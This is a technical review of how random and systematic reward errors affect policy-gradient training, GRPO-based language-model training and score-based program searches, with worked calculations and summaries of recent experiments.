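Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) prove in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that if a policy puts all its probability on one output, the average and variance of the ordinary update are both zero, however noisy the rewards are. A softmax policy never quite reaches this point, but both become very small near it.

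Garg and colleagues propose an update that does use the noise. It drops π from the formula, leaving η(R − b)e_y. If b is exactly the average reward, the average update is the same as before. But an error now moves the parameter of the sampled output by ηε even if the policy always chooses that output. The parameter changes at random until other outputs become likely enough to be sampled. In their experiments, this update recovered from a bad starting policy more reliably than the ordinary one. Averaging over larger batches weakens the effect.

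How weak the noise is also depends on the type of policy. For policies that choose a number from a normal distribution, *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) gives an update that contains the inverse of the policy's variance, so reward noise moves the mean more strongly as the policy becomes more certain. Language models choose tokens with a softmax, so their behaviour is closer to the first case.

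A softmax policy with a separate parameter for each output also gets stuck for a different reason than RLS does. The average change in θᵢ is ηπᵢ times the difference between output i's reward and the average reward. This is never negative for the best output, so the clean update always points towards that output, but the update is tiny if the output is rare. If s = 0.1 per cent, η = 0.01, and the reward gap and σ are both 1, the clean signal raises z by 1 in about 100,000 steps. Noise alone would take about 10 million steps to move z that far, and would be as likely to lower z as to raise it. In a real language model, outputs share parameters, so true local optima can exist as well.

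### Why RLS responds differently

Because RLS uses only the order of two scores, errors that average zero can still change how it moves on average. If each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, RLS accepts a neighbour that is one point worse about 24 per cent of the time, instead of never, and one that is one point better about 76 per cent of the time, instead of always.

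If the two neighbours are equally likely, the errors reduce the average gain per proposal from 0.5 points to 0.26. At a local optimum, every neighbour is worse, so a search without noise stays where it is, while the same errors allow it to leave. In a plain policy gradient, the errors don't change the average weights, which are +1 for an output one point above the baseline and −1 for an output one point below.

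### Can noisy steps smooth the objective?

Noise may affect where training ends even if it leaves the average update unchanged. Each step changes the point at which the next gradient is computed, and the gradient may be different there. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) uses this fact to explain how stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, can escape local optima. SGD minimises a loss f, so a local optimum here is a dip, not a peak.

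Let x be the current parameters and let the noisy gradient be ∇f(x) + ω, where ω has mean zero. Kleinberg and colleagues follow the point y = x − η∇f(x), which the next step would reach without noise. The actual step lands at y − ηω, and the algorithm computes its next gradient there. On average, y therefore moves by

−η∇E[f(y − ηω)],

which is a gradient step on a smoothed version of f. At each point, the smoothed function is the average of f over the places where the noise might send the search.

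This smoothing can remove narrow dips. If f is a broad bowl with a ripple of wavelength 1, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks the ripple to less than 1 per cent of its height, while a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 82 per cent. In an example by Kleinberg and colleagues, descent without noise stopped in many dips of a spiky function. A little noise still left some runs in bad dips. A moderate amount brought all 100 runs close to the target, but too much made the search wander at random. Reducing the noise in stages brought the runs even closer.

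Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem assumes that, after smoothing, the slope points towards a particular solution from everywhere in the region. With probability at least 1/2, SGD then gets close to that solution and stays there for a chosen number of further steps. The solution need not be the best one on the original function. They found that the assumption held along the training paths of modern neural networks, where the noise came from using a random batch of data at each step.

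Reward errors could smooth a policy's objective in the same way, but the effect is small if the steps are small. In the two-output example with s = 1 per cent, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the noise in one step moves z by about 0.001, so it smooths only features about that narrow. To second order, these errors raise the average probability of the better output by only about 0.5 per cent of the increase that the clean signal produces with a reward gap of 1.

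Training is noisy even without reward errors, because the policy samples its outputs at random. If half the outputs are correct, rewards of 0 and 1 already have a variance of 0.25. Additive judge errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise it to 0.34. A developer who wanted noisier steps could sample fewer outputs per update, which also saves computation.

### What GRPO does with random errors

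GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so small reward errors can produce large updates. Gupta and Joshi write the advantage of output i in a group of G as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε₀),

where std is the standard deviation and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose all eight outputs in a group are correct, and a faulty checker has a 10 per cent chance of flipping each reward. The probability of at least one flip is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. If exactly one flip occurs, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The flipped output gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whereas a correct checker would have produced no update.

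Each output is equally likely to be flipped, so its average advantage is still zero. The errors add only variance, as in the plain policy gradient, but GRPO magnifies it. At a flip rate of 1 per cent, only 8 per cent of such groups contain a flip, but a single flipped output still gets an advantage of −2.65. Similarly, if a judge adds a normally distributed error to each of eight equal true rewards, GRPO divides the errors by their standard deviation within the group, so the advantages are as large when the error has a standard deviation of 0.01 as when it has one of 1.

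DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal. If noise flips 10 per cent of rewards, this filter would remove only 43 per cent of the groups in which all eight outputs are correct. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so smaller errors have smaller effects.

Under GRPO, reward noise cannot change a policy that always gives the same output, even with this magnification. If all eight outputs are identical, they share one gradient and their advantages sum to zero, so the update is zero whatever the errors are. A policy that gives one output with probability 99 per cent produces such a group 92 per cent of the time. Long texts seldom repeat word for word, so a real model would still drift between different wordings of the same approach. But noise cannot directly reinforce an approach that the model has not sampled.

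### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Random flips of a checker's binary reward also weaken the signal, because a flip either lowers the reward of a correct output (a false negative) or raises that of a wrong one (a false positive). Youden's index J is the rate at which the checker accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

If the evaluator misjudges 10 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, correct outputs get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so J = 0.8. The noisy reward therefore equals 0.8 times the clean reward, plus 0.1, plus a random error with mean zero and variance 0.09. The baseline removes the constant, so the average plain policy-gradient update is exactly 0.8 times the clean one. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

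Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. They group a model's answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches, each either correct or wrong, and follow the total probability p of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one correct and one wrong approach, p changes at the average rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ(p))·p²(1 − p)²,

where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

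- If J > 0, the probability of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts at random.
- If J < 0, the probability of wrong answers rises towards one.

In all three cases, p stays at 1 if it starts there. Training can only amplify correct approaches that the model already samples, and no amount of reward noise makes the model produce an output that has zero probability. The random drift from scoring only a few outputs at a time also vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

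Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems, using groups of eight and no penalty for drift, and randomly flipped the unit-test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8 per cent with correct rewards, 18.6 per cent at J = 0.7, 13.4 per cent at J = 0 and 0.16 per cent at J = −0.1. These results agree with the predicted directions.

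### Does noise change only the speed?

For positive J, Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but the policy still ends up with only correct answers. They say, for example, that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as with correct rewards. This simple rule does not follow from their own formulas for late training. Without false negatives, p eventually falls as 4/(η²Jt²). With any fixed rate a of false negatives, it falls only as √(a(1 − a))/(ηJt), so halving p requires multiplying the training time t by 2 instead of about 1.4.

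The table shows how long p takes to fall from 50 per cent to various levels, in units of 1/η. The times come from integrating the equation for dp/dt. Both noisy columns have J = 0.9.

| Remaining probability of a wrong answer | No errors | 10% false positives | 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 67 | 346 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 211 | 3,350 |

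If noise only slowed learning by a constant factor of 1/J, both noisy columns would be 1.11 times the first. False positives slow it by less than that, but with false negatives the policy takes 17 times as long to get down to 0.01 per cent, and the factor keeps growing at lower levels. The limit is still zero in all three cases, but the policy ends up the same only if training can continue indefinitely.

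The large difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When nearly all answers are correct and the checker makes no errors, rewards hardly vary, so a rare wrong answer gets a very large negative advantage. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, which removes this amplification.

A group of eight cannot produce such a large advantage, because one failure among eight outputs gets an advantage no lower than −2.65. Therefore, once wrong answers are much rarer than one in eight, p falls as 1/t even without errors. With 10 per cent false negatives, the average advantage of a rare wrong answer is about −2.1, and reducing p from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes about 430 units of time, compared with 340 without errors. Noise does mainly affect the speed of learning at this group size, but the slowdown is 26 per cent rather than the 11 per cent expected from J.

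The same calculation applies in reverse to a policy that is almost always wrong. In groups of eight, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 1 per cent takes about 3,700 units of time without errors and 4,700 with 10 per cent false positives. False positives slow the improvement because they reduce the advantage of the rare correct output. On Hurdle, by contrast, errors help a search leave a bad position.

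This also explains a result that seems to contradict the late-training formulas. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers with J = 0.3. The model reached 16.0 per cent accuracy with 70 per cent false negatives, but only 14.6 per cent with 70 per cent false positives. They explain this ordering by the faster 1/t² decay without false negatives, but that formula would favour the checker with false positives. It also did not apply, because it describes nearly perfect policies and the model was still wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. Under the equation for dp/dt, learning at the starting accuracy is about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The advantage reverses once more than half the answers are correct.

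When training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, reward noise can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens the reward signal, which moves that point closer to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and the reward term is 20 times as strong as the penalty. By the equation that Rad and colleagues give for this case, training settles at 3.1 per cent wrong answers with correct rewards and 6.4 per cent when the reward is flipped for 10 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and longer training does not close this gap.

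If developers know the two error rates, they can correct the average reward by subtracting the false-positive rate, then dividing by J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small set of labelled examples and assumes J is positive. The correction restores the average signal but increases the random error, raising its variance from 0.09 to 0.14 at J = 0.8.

### Searches that keep or discard outputs by score

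Some systems use language models for hill climbing. The model proposes changes to a program or prompt, an evaluator scores the result, and a selection rule determines what to keep. The search changes the program or prompt but not the language model's parameters.

*EvoRank* (2026) describes a typical evolutionary program search. At each step, the system takes a parent from a database of programs and shows the parent's code, scores and feedback to a language model. The model edits certain parts of the code, and the system evaluates the new program and adds it to the database. Several partly separate populations occasionally exchange their best programs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses a rule closer to RLS. After each experiment, the agent compares the new design with the current best and commits or discards the change, a procedure the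 paper calls greedy hill-climbing.

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) analyses such a search when the system rescores both programs at every comparison. If the scoring errors are normal with standard deviation σ, small differences in quality matter about as much as they would in a search at a fixed temperature of 0.89σ. If every edit is small and the search runs long enough, the share of time it spends on each program is proportional to the share that program would get from editing without selection, multiplied by e^(1.13f/σ), where f is the program's true quality. With σ = 0.01, an improvement of 0.01 makes a program about three times as common. If the evaluator uses a random batch of tasks, quadrupling the batch size halves the temperature.

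Li tested this on programs for packing items into bins and planning short tours, using two Claude models to propose edits. The evaluator scored each pair of programs on 1, 4, 16 or 64 tasks out of 200. In all seven settings, average quality late in a run of 150 steps was highest with 64 tasks, the least noisy score. In one bin-packing setting, it was 0.9500 with one task and 0.9541 with 64. Li did not compare these runs with noise-free ones, so a small amount of noise might still help. A step with 64 tasks also uses 64 times as many evaluations as a step with one.

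The temperature formula predicted the direction of the effect but often not its size. When the model edited existing programs for bin packing, the average over six runs from the standard starting program fell short of the prediction at every batch size. In a separate test on prompts, the search did better than predicted. Runs from different starting programs had not clearly reached a common level after 300 steps, so the long-run formula may not have applied yet.

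Errors from scoring on a random batch of tasks resemble the normal posterior noise that failed on Hurdle, because they affect every comparison and rarely hide a large loss. An occasional evaluator crash would be closer to one-bit prior noise. If the current program scores zero because of a crash, the search will accept almost any working alternative, even a much worse one. As on Hurdle, this could help the search escape a local optimum only if it rescored the current program and there was a path of improvements from the alternative.

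Many systems instead keep the old score or reuse the same tasks, so a lucky result persists. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring rewrite if it beats the current one. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points when the models reused 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when they reused 256. The larger set also led to greater real improvement on question classification, but not on school mathematics.

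After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the current instructions. Fresh errors do not help here. Suppose every proposal lowers accuracy by two points, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of eight points, which is typical for 16 tasks. A loop that tests one proposal per step accepts it about 40 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.8 points per step on average, while each accepted change looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang drew new tasks for every round in one setting, with three runs, and the final gain did not increase.

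Some systems combine selection with training. In drug discovery, for example, a generative model proposes molecules, the system keeps the best ones and retrains the model on them. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) treats noise in the scores as a drawback. To confirm an improvement of size Δ, the system needs a number of repeated evaluations proportional to σ²/Δ², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. To keep the search from getting stuck, every molecule has a small minimum probability of being proposed. This guarantees that the search will eventually find the best molecule, but with 10¹² candidates that minimum can be at most 1 in 10¹².

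Designers can also keep weaker candidates on purpose. *Organon* (2026) reports an agent that adjusts its own evolutionary search. On several tasks, it ranked candidates by their average score over repeated evaluations. On one task, it also devoted about 18 per cent of its selections to descendants of failed programs, with instructions to repair them. On another, it gave programs that scored zero a small chance of selection because it had found that they contained the real designs. The agent could therefore return to promising failures without needing an evaluation error to inflate their scores.

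## Do random reward errors help in practice?

The clearest gains from random reward errors come from simulated robotics. Ma and colleagues' method, Random Reward Perturbation, adds a normally distributed error with mean zero to the reward after every action. By default, the error's standard deviation starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero over the first 30 per cent of training. This schedule resembles the falling temperature in simulated annealing, and it lets the agent explore early and learn from correct rewards later.

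### Adding noise on purpose in simulated robotics

In Ma and colleagues' nine tasks, simulated robots had to walk, run or stand up, an arm had to push, slide or lift a block, and a hand had to turn an object. Each task had a version with a dense reward, which measures progress, such as how far the block has moved towards its target, and a version with a sparse reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. They added the noise to two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor–critic (SAC). SAC learns from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions.

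Noise raised the final score in all 36 comparisons (nine tasks, two kinds of reward, two algorithms), which is too consistent to be chance. With sparse rewards, ordinary SAC and PPO both scored 0 at pushing a block, while the noisy versions scored 76 and 40. The gains were mostly smaller with dense rewards. At turning a pen, for example, SAC rose from 100 to 124 and PPO from 114 to 130. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction, because most of the published spreads are 0.00 and a few are infinite, so we can learn little from them about how much the results vary between training runs.

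ExploRS, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, scored even higher than noisy SAC on eight of the nine sparse tasks. But reward noise needs no extra networks and almost no extra computation. Where the noise is added also matters. NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's parameters, scored close to zero on most of the sparse tasks.

The theorems in the paper concern the variety of the agent's behaviour, not local optima. Ma and colleagues first show that noisy training targets make a model's outputs differ more from one input to another. They then argue, for two older algorithms, DQN and A2C, that more varied outputs lead to more varied sequences of states. This doesn't always follow, because if noise raised the estimated value of every action in a state by the same amount, the estimates would vary more between states but the policy would not change. Even if behaviour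 does become more varied, the theorems don't show that it leads to a better solution, so only the experiments support the claim that noise helps agents escape local optima.

Many of these gains have little to do with local optima as defined for hill climbers. In a sparse task, an agent that never reaches the goal gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so it is on a plateau, not a peak. Random errors make it change its behaviour, but RLS can cross a plateau without them because it accepts moves to equally good solutions.

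A task called MountainCar comes closer to showing an escape from a local optimum. A car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the top but loses some reward for the force it uses. Applying no force is a local optimum, because a little force lowers the reward without getting the car to the top. Ordinary SAC settled there, while SAC with noise found the top and learned the best policy. But the noise was strongest at the start of training, so it may have kept the agent from ever settling there. To demonstrate an escape, researchers would have to add noise after an agent had already settled on applying no force.

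These results may not carry over to language models. The SAC version stores each error with its experience and reuses it whenever that experience comes up again. Until the errors fade, they act partly like fixed errors and can pull the agent in the same direction many times. The PPO version uses fresh errors, but its policy draws forces from a normal distribution, so reward noise keeps its effect as the policy becomes more certain. This is not the case for a language model's softmax policy. Ma and colleagues also say their method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks are very long.

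### Reversed rewards in language-model training

Most experiments on language models test how much noise training can tolerate, not whether noise helps. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all sampled answers, so correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent with correct rewards and 72.02 per cent with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions. At 50 per cent, where the reward contains no information about correctness, training collapsed.

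This experiment cannot separate the effects of fresh and fixed errors. With a batch size of 128, the 150 steps shown cover at most about 19,000 questions, so hardly any question would have come up twice.

The run with rewards reversed on 20 per cent of questions peaked higher than the clean run on two other tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Lv and colleagues attribute this to fluctuation. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

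Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 per cent of its questions. Youden's index J is still 0.4 at that rate, so in theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen on open-ended questions, using reward models whose errors are fixed and whose accuracies were 65, 75 and 85 per cent. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the 85 per cent model to the one trained with the 75 per cent model by only 4 percentage points, and to the one trained with the 65 per cent model by 25 points. Accuracy may not be the only cause of the 25-point margin, because the 65 per cent model also gave most answers similar scores.

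Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated many of their runs, which makes it easier to tell real differences from chance. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for its group of 16 outputs.

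The average best score was below the clean average of 90.0 at all eight noise rates tested, which ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. Up to 20 per cent, the differences were small enough to be chance. At 10 per cent, for example, the noisy runs scored 0.6 points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. At 30 per cent they scored about 2 points lower, and the interval no longer included zero. At 40 per cent they scored 8 points lower.

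The table also includes Rad and colleagues' results on Python code. Scores are percentages, on a different test for each study.

| Study and model | Random errors | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% of questions reversed | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of groups reversed | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Same | 30% of groups reversed | 90.0 | 88.0 |
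| Same | 10% of single outputs reversed | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | J = 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Same | J = 0.3, all false negatives | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Same | J = 0.3, all false positives | 20.8 | 14.6 |

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes other experiments in which noise hurt performance. In the tests of noise-corrected GRPO, independent flips lowered the score by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, although part of that loss may be because the training setup lacked the usual limit on single updates. Xu and colleagues studied natural errors made by a mathematics checker that rejected some correct answers. Accuracy was 51.8 per cent with these errors and 54.5 per cent after they repaired them.

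### Did noise ever beat correct rewards?

A few of Plesner and colleagues' comparisons favour noise. A second model, GLM4 9B, finished at 89.5 with 10 per cent of groups reversed and at 88.4 without noise. With three runs of each, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The model's best score during training was slightly lower with noise.

The largest apparent gain is in the share of programs that pass all three tests. Qwen3 8B reached 84.1 per cent with 10 per cent of groups reversed and 81.4 per cent without noise, with two runs in each condition. These are the best scores from any point in training. The researchers evaluated most of the later noisy runs twice as often as the clean ones, which gave the noisy runs more chances of a lucky result.

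Another experiment varied false positives and false negatives separately, with only one run at almost all of its 25 settings. The best score was 90.6. Clean runs average 90.0 and typically differ by about one point, so the best of 25 clean runs would probably score around 92. Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from such comparisons that noise improves learning.

That experiment also cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. A false-negative event turned every test result in the group into a fail, and a false-positive event turned every result into a pass. Either event alone gives all outputs the same reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. If both occur, passes become fails and fails become passes. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the learning signal unchanged, except through a separate penalty for badly formatted outputs.

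### Whole groups and single outputs

At the same error rate of 10 per cent, reversing the rewards of single outputs did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. Single-output errors lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B, while whole-group errors lowered it by less than 1 point. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

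Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60 per cent of it at p = 0.2. The average update therefore points the right way as long as p is below 0.5.

Groups in which all outputs are equally good may explain much of the difference. If noise flips every reward in such a group, the rewards are still equal and GRPO makes no update. If noise flips individual rewards at random, with a 10 per cent chance for each, about four in five such groups of 16 will contain a false difference, which GRPO then magnifies. Groups of equally good outputs become common late in training, when the model passes about nine tests in ten.

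Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, that errors on single outputs would only slow learning, so they reversed the rewards for whole questions. Each view may be right for its own algorithm, since PPO does not divide rewards by the spread within each group.

### Has anyone measured an escape?

Plesner and colleagues observed a policy-gradient method leaving a local optimum because of noise, though on the Ackley function rather than in a language model. This function has one deep minimum surrounded by many shallow ones. The policy drew points from a normal distribution of fixed width, and training moved the centre of that distribution. From three different starting points, the runs without noise stayed near where they began. With random errors added to the reward, some runs moved towards the deepest minimum.

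This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account of how noisy steps can carry a search past narrow dips. The policy's fixed width also matters because it keeps the policy sampling different points, whereas a softmax policy can put nearly all its probability on one action. Plesner and colleagues present the runs as an illustration and did not repeat them often enough to estimate how reliably noise helps.

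None of the experiments with reversed rewards included a comparable test on a language model. Researchers could take a model that has stopped improving under correct rewards and continue training several copies, some with random reward errors and some without. They would then train all the copies with correct rewards and check whether the ones exposed to errors could solve problems that the others never solve. Training another set of copies with smaller groups would show whether any benefit came from the reward errors themselves or from more erratic updates in general.

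### Gains from spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and obtained large gains from rewards that were uninformative or misleading about correctness. One reward was decided by a coin toss for each output. Another was used only on questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. A third rewarded any output that put an answer in the required box. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

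| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The model's own wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Correct rewards still gave the best results, but the gain from coin-toss rewards is surprising because they have J = 0, where Rad and colleagues' theory and experiments show almost no learning. The gains also depended on the model. Llama models and OLMo, an open model with published training data, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

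One explanation is that training strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 worked through the problem in Python code, although the model could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent.

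This habit can account for only about half of the gain from the coin toss. If the accuracies with and without code did not change but every answer used code, overall accuracy would rise from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points instead of the actual 21.4.

Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the expected format. Before training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6 per cent in Shao and colleagues' experiment but 5 per cent in Lv and colleagues', which used a different prompt. Much of its rise to 72 per cent in the second experiment may therefore reflect better presentation of answers it could already find. Lv and colleagues also reached 70.2 per cent by rewarding phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer, but accuracy later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

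Format matters in Plesner and colleagues' experiments too. When they reversed half of all groups, Qwen3 8B still improved from 48.7 to an average best score of 59.9. But the noise never altered the reward of −0.25 for an output without a proper code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers even though the test results were random.

### How a coin toss can favour old habits

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss result to clipping, GRPO's limit on single updates. GRPO can take several steps on the same outputs. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction over those steps, often 20 per cent, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. A token that starts at 1 per cent reaches this limit at 1.2 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent can never reach it, because the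 limit would be 108 per cent.

When rewards are random, clipping can limit increases in the probability of rare tokens without imposing the same limit on common ones. It also limits how far the probability of either kind can fall. Clipping can therefore change the policy on average even when the rewards are random, and the result may be good or bad depending on the model's existing behaviour.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across outputs. The paper cautions that a policy with low entropy may have settled on a poor solution. If clipping favours common outputs, random rewards would make the policy less likely to leave a local optimum, even while its accuracy improved.

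Memorised test questions are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, where test material was already in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers in Qwen models that switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, its tests count questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so they partly assume the explanation they examine.

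Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, give some support to this account. Correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so even the largest of these gains is less than two extra correct answers. In the revised paper, they warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

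### Wrong answer keys that were partly right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the result for wrong answers. They checked 20 random examples from Shao and colleagues' set of supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. The original key listed only one answer for some problems that had several valid ones, and the checker sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

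They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a program and a second language model compared them with the supposedly wrong labels. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the language model. The cleaning removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, compared with a 5-point gap in Shao and colleagues' experiment. With the cleaned set, the gap was 10 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. Across these tests, training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box, so any gain over the untrained model need not come from better reasoning.

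This correction does not affect the coin-toss result, which used no labels. Zhu and Kang tested random numbers as answer keys, and accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. But a random key is a fixed error that gives nearly every correct answer a reward of 0 and rewards only outputs that match the random number, whereas a coin toss rewards correct and incorrect answers equally often.

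Zhu and Kang also measured how many problems the model could solve at least once in several attempts. If wrong labels had led it to new approaches, this number should have risen. The model trained on wrong labels did better than the untrained model on a single attempt but up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts. Training on correct labels increased the number of solvable problems. Wrong labels therefore seem to have reduced the range of approaches the model tried.

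This is partly because the labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it could easily earn rewards by repeating its own mistakes. The average reward was 149 per cent higher on the noisy data, while the policy's entropy fell by 9 per cent. Mixing wrong labels with correct ones did not help in any proportion tested. The loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 per cent.

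Changing the algorithm did not make up for the bad labels. With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a method that corrects for known error rates, did about as well as ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, all scored more than 3 points lower than a model trained on correct labels. Correction methods assume that errors are random, but those from a wrong answer key are not.

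Human annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models on both versions, and accuracy was 5 to 12 points lower with the original labels.

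## Reward errors that help by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs

Some reward errors speed up policy-gradient training because they consistently, rather than randomly, underrate a likely but mediocre output that the policy would otherwise settle on for a long time. Such an output is the closest thing in policy-gradient training to a hill climber's local optimum.

### How a mediocre output draws in probability

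Suppose a policy can give three outputs to a prompt. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The policy starts with probabilities of 1, 30 and 69 per cent, so the average reward is 0.16 and the advantages are +0.84, +0.34 and −0.16.

In a softmax policy with one parameter, or logit, per output, each logit changes at an average rate equal to its output's probability times that output's advantage. This rate is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the best output and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's logit grows about 12 times as fast because the policy samples that output 30 times as often, even though its advantage is less than half as large.

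The table shows how the policy changes over time if every update equals its average. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so one unit is 100 updates when the step size is 0.01.

| Time | Best output | Mediocre output | Bad output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 69% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 72% | 26% | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.5% | 96% | 3.5% | 0.49 |
| 170 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
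| 640 | 80% | 20% | almost 0 | 0.90 |

The best output's logit never falls, but its probability does, because the mediocre output's logit rises faster. By time 40 the average reward is close to 0.5, so the mediocre output has almost no advantage left, and the best output is too rare to have much effect. Unlike RLS at a local optimum, the policy eventually escapes, but it spends most of the run producing mainly the mediocre output.

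Now suppose the proxy reward scores the mediocre output 0. The average proxy reward is initially 0.01, so the mediocre output's advantage is −0.01 and its logit falls from the start. The policy reaches an average true reward of 0.9 after about 77 units instead of 640.

The error lowers the average true reward early in training. After 50 units, the average is about 0.21 with the error and 0.49 without it, and the run with the error catches up only after about 68 units. A small error would not prevent the detour, because the best output's logit grows faster from the start only if the mediocre output scores below about 0.06.

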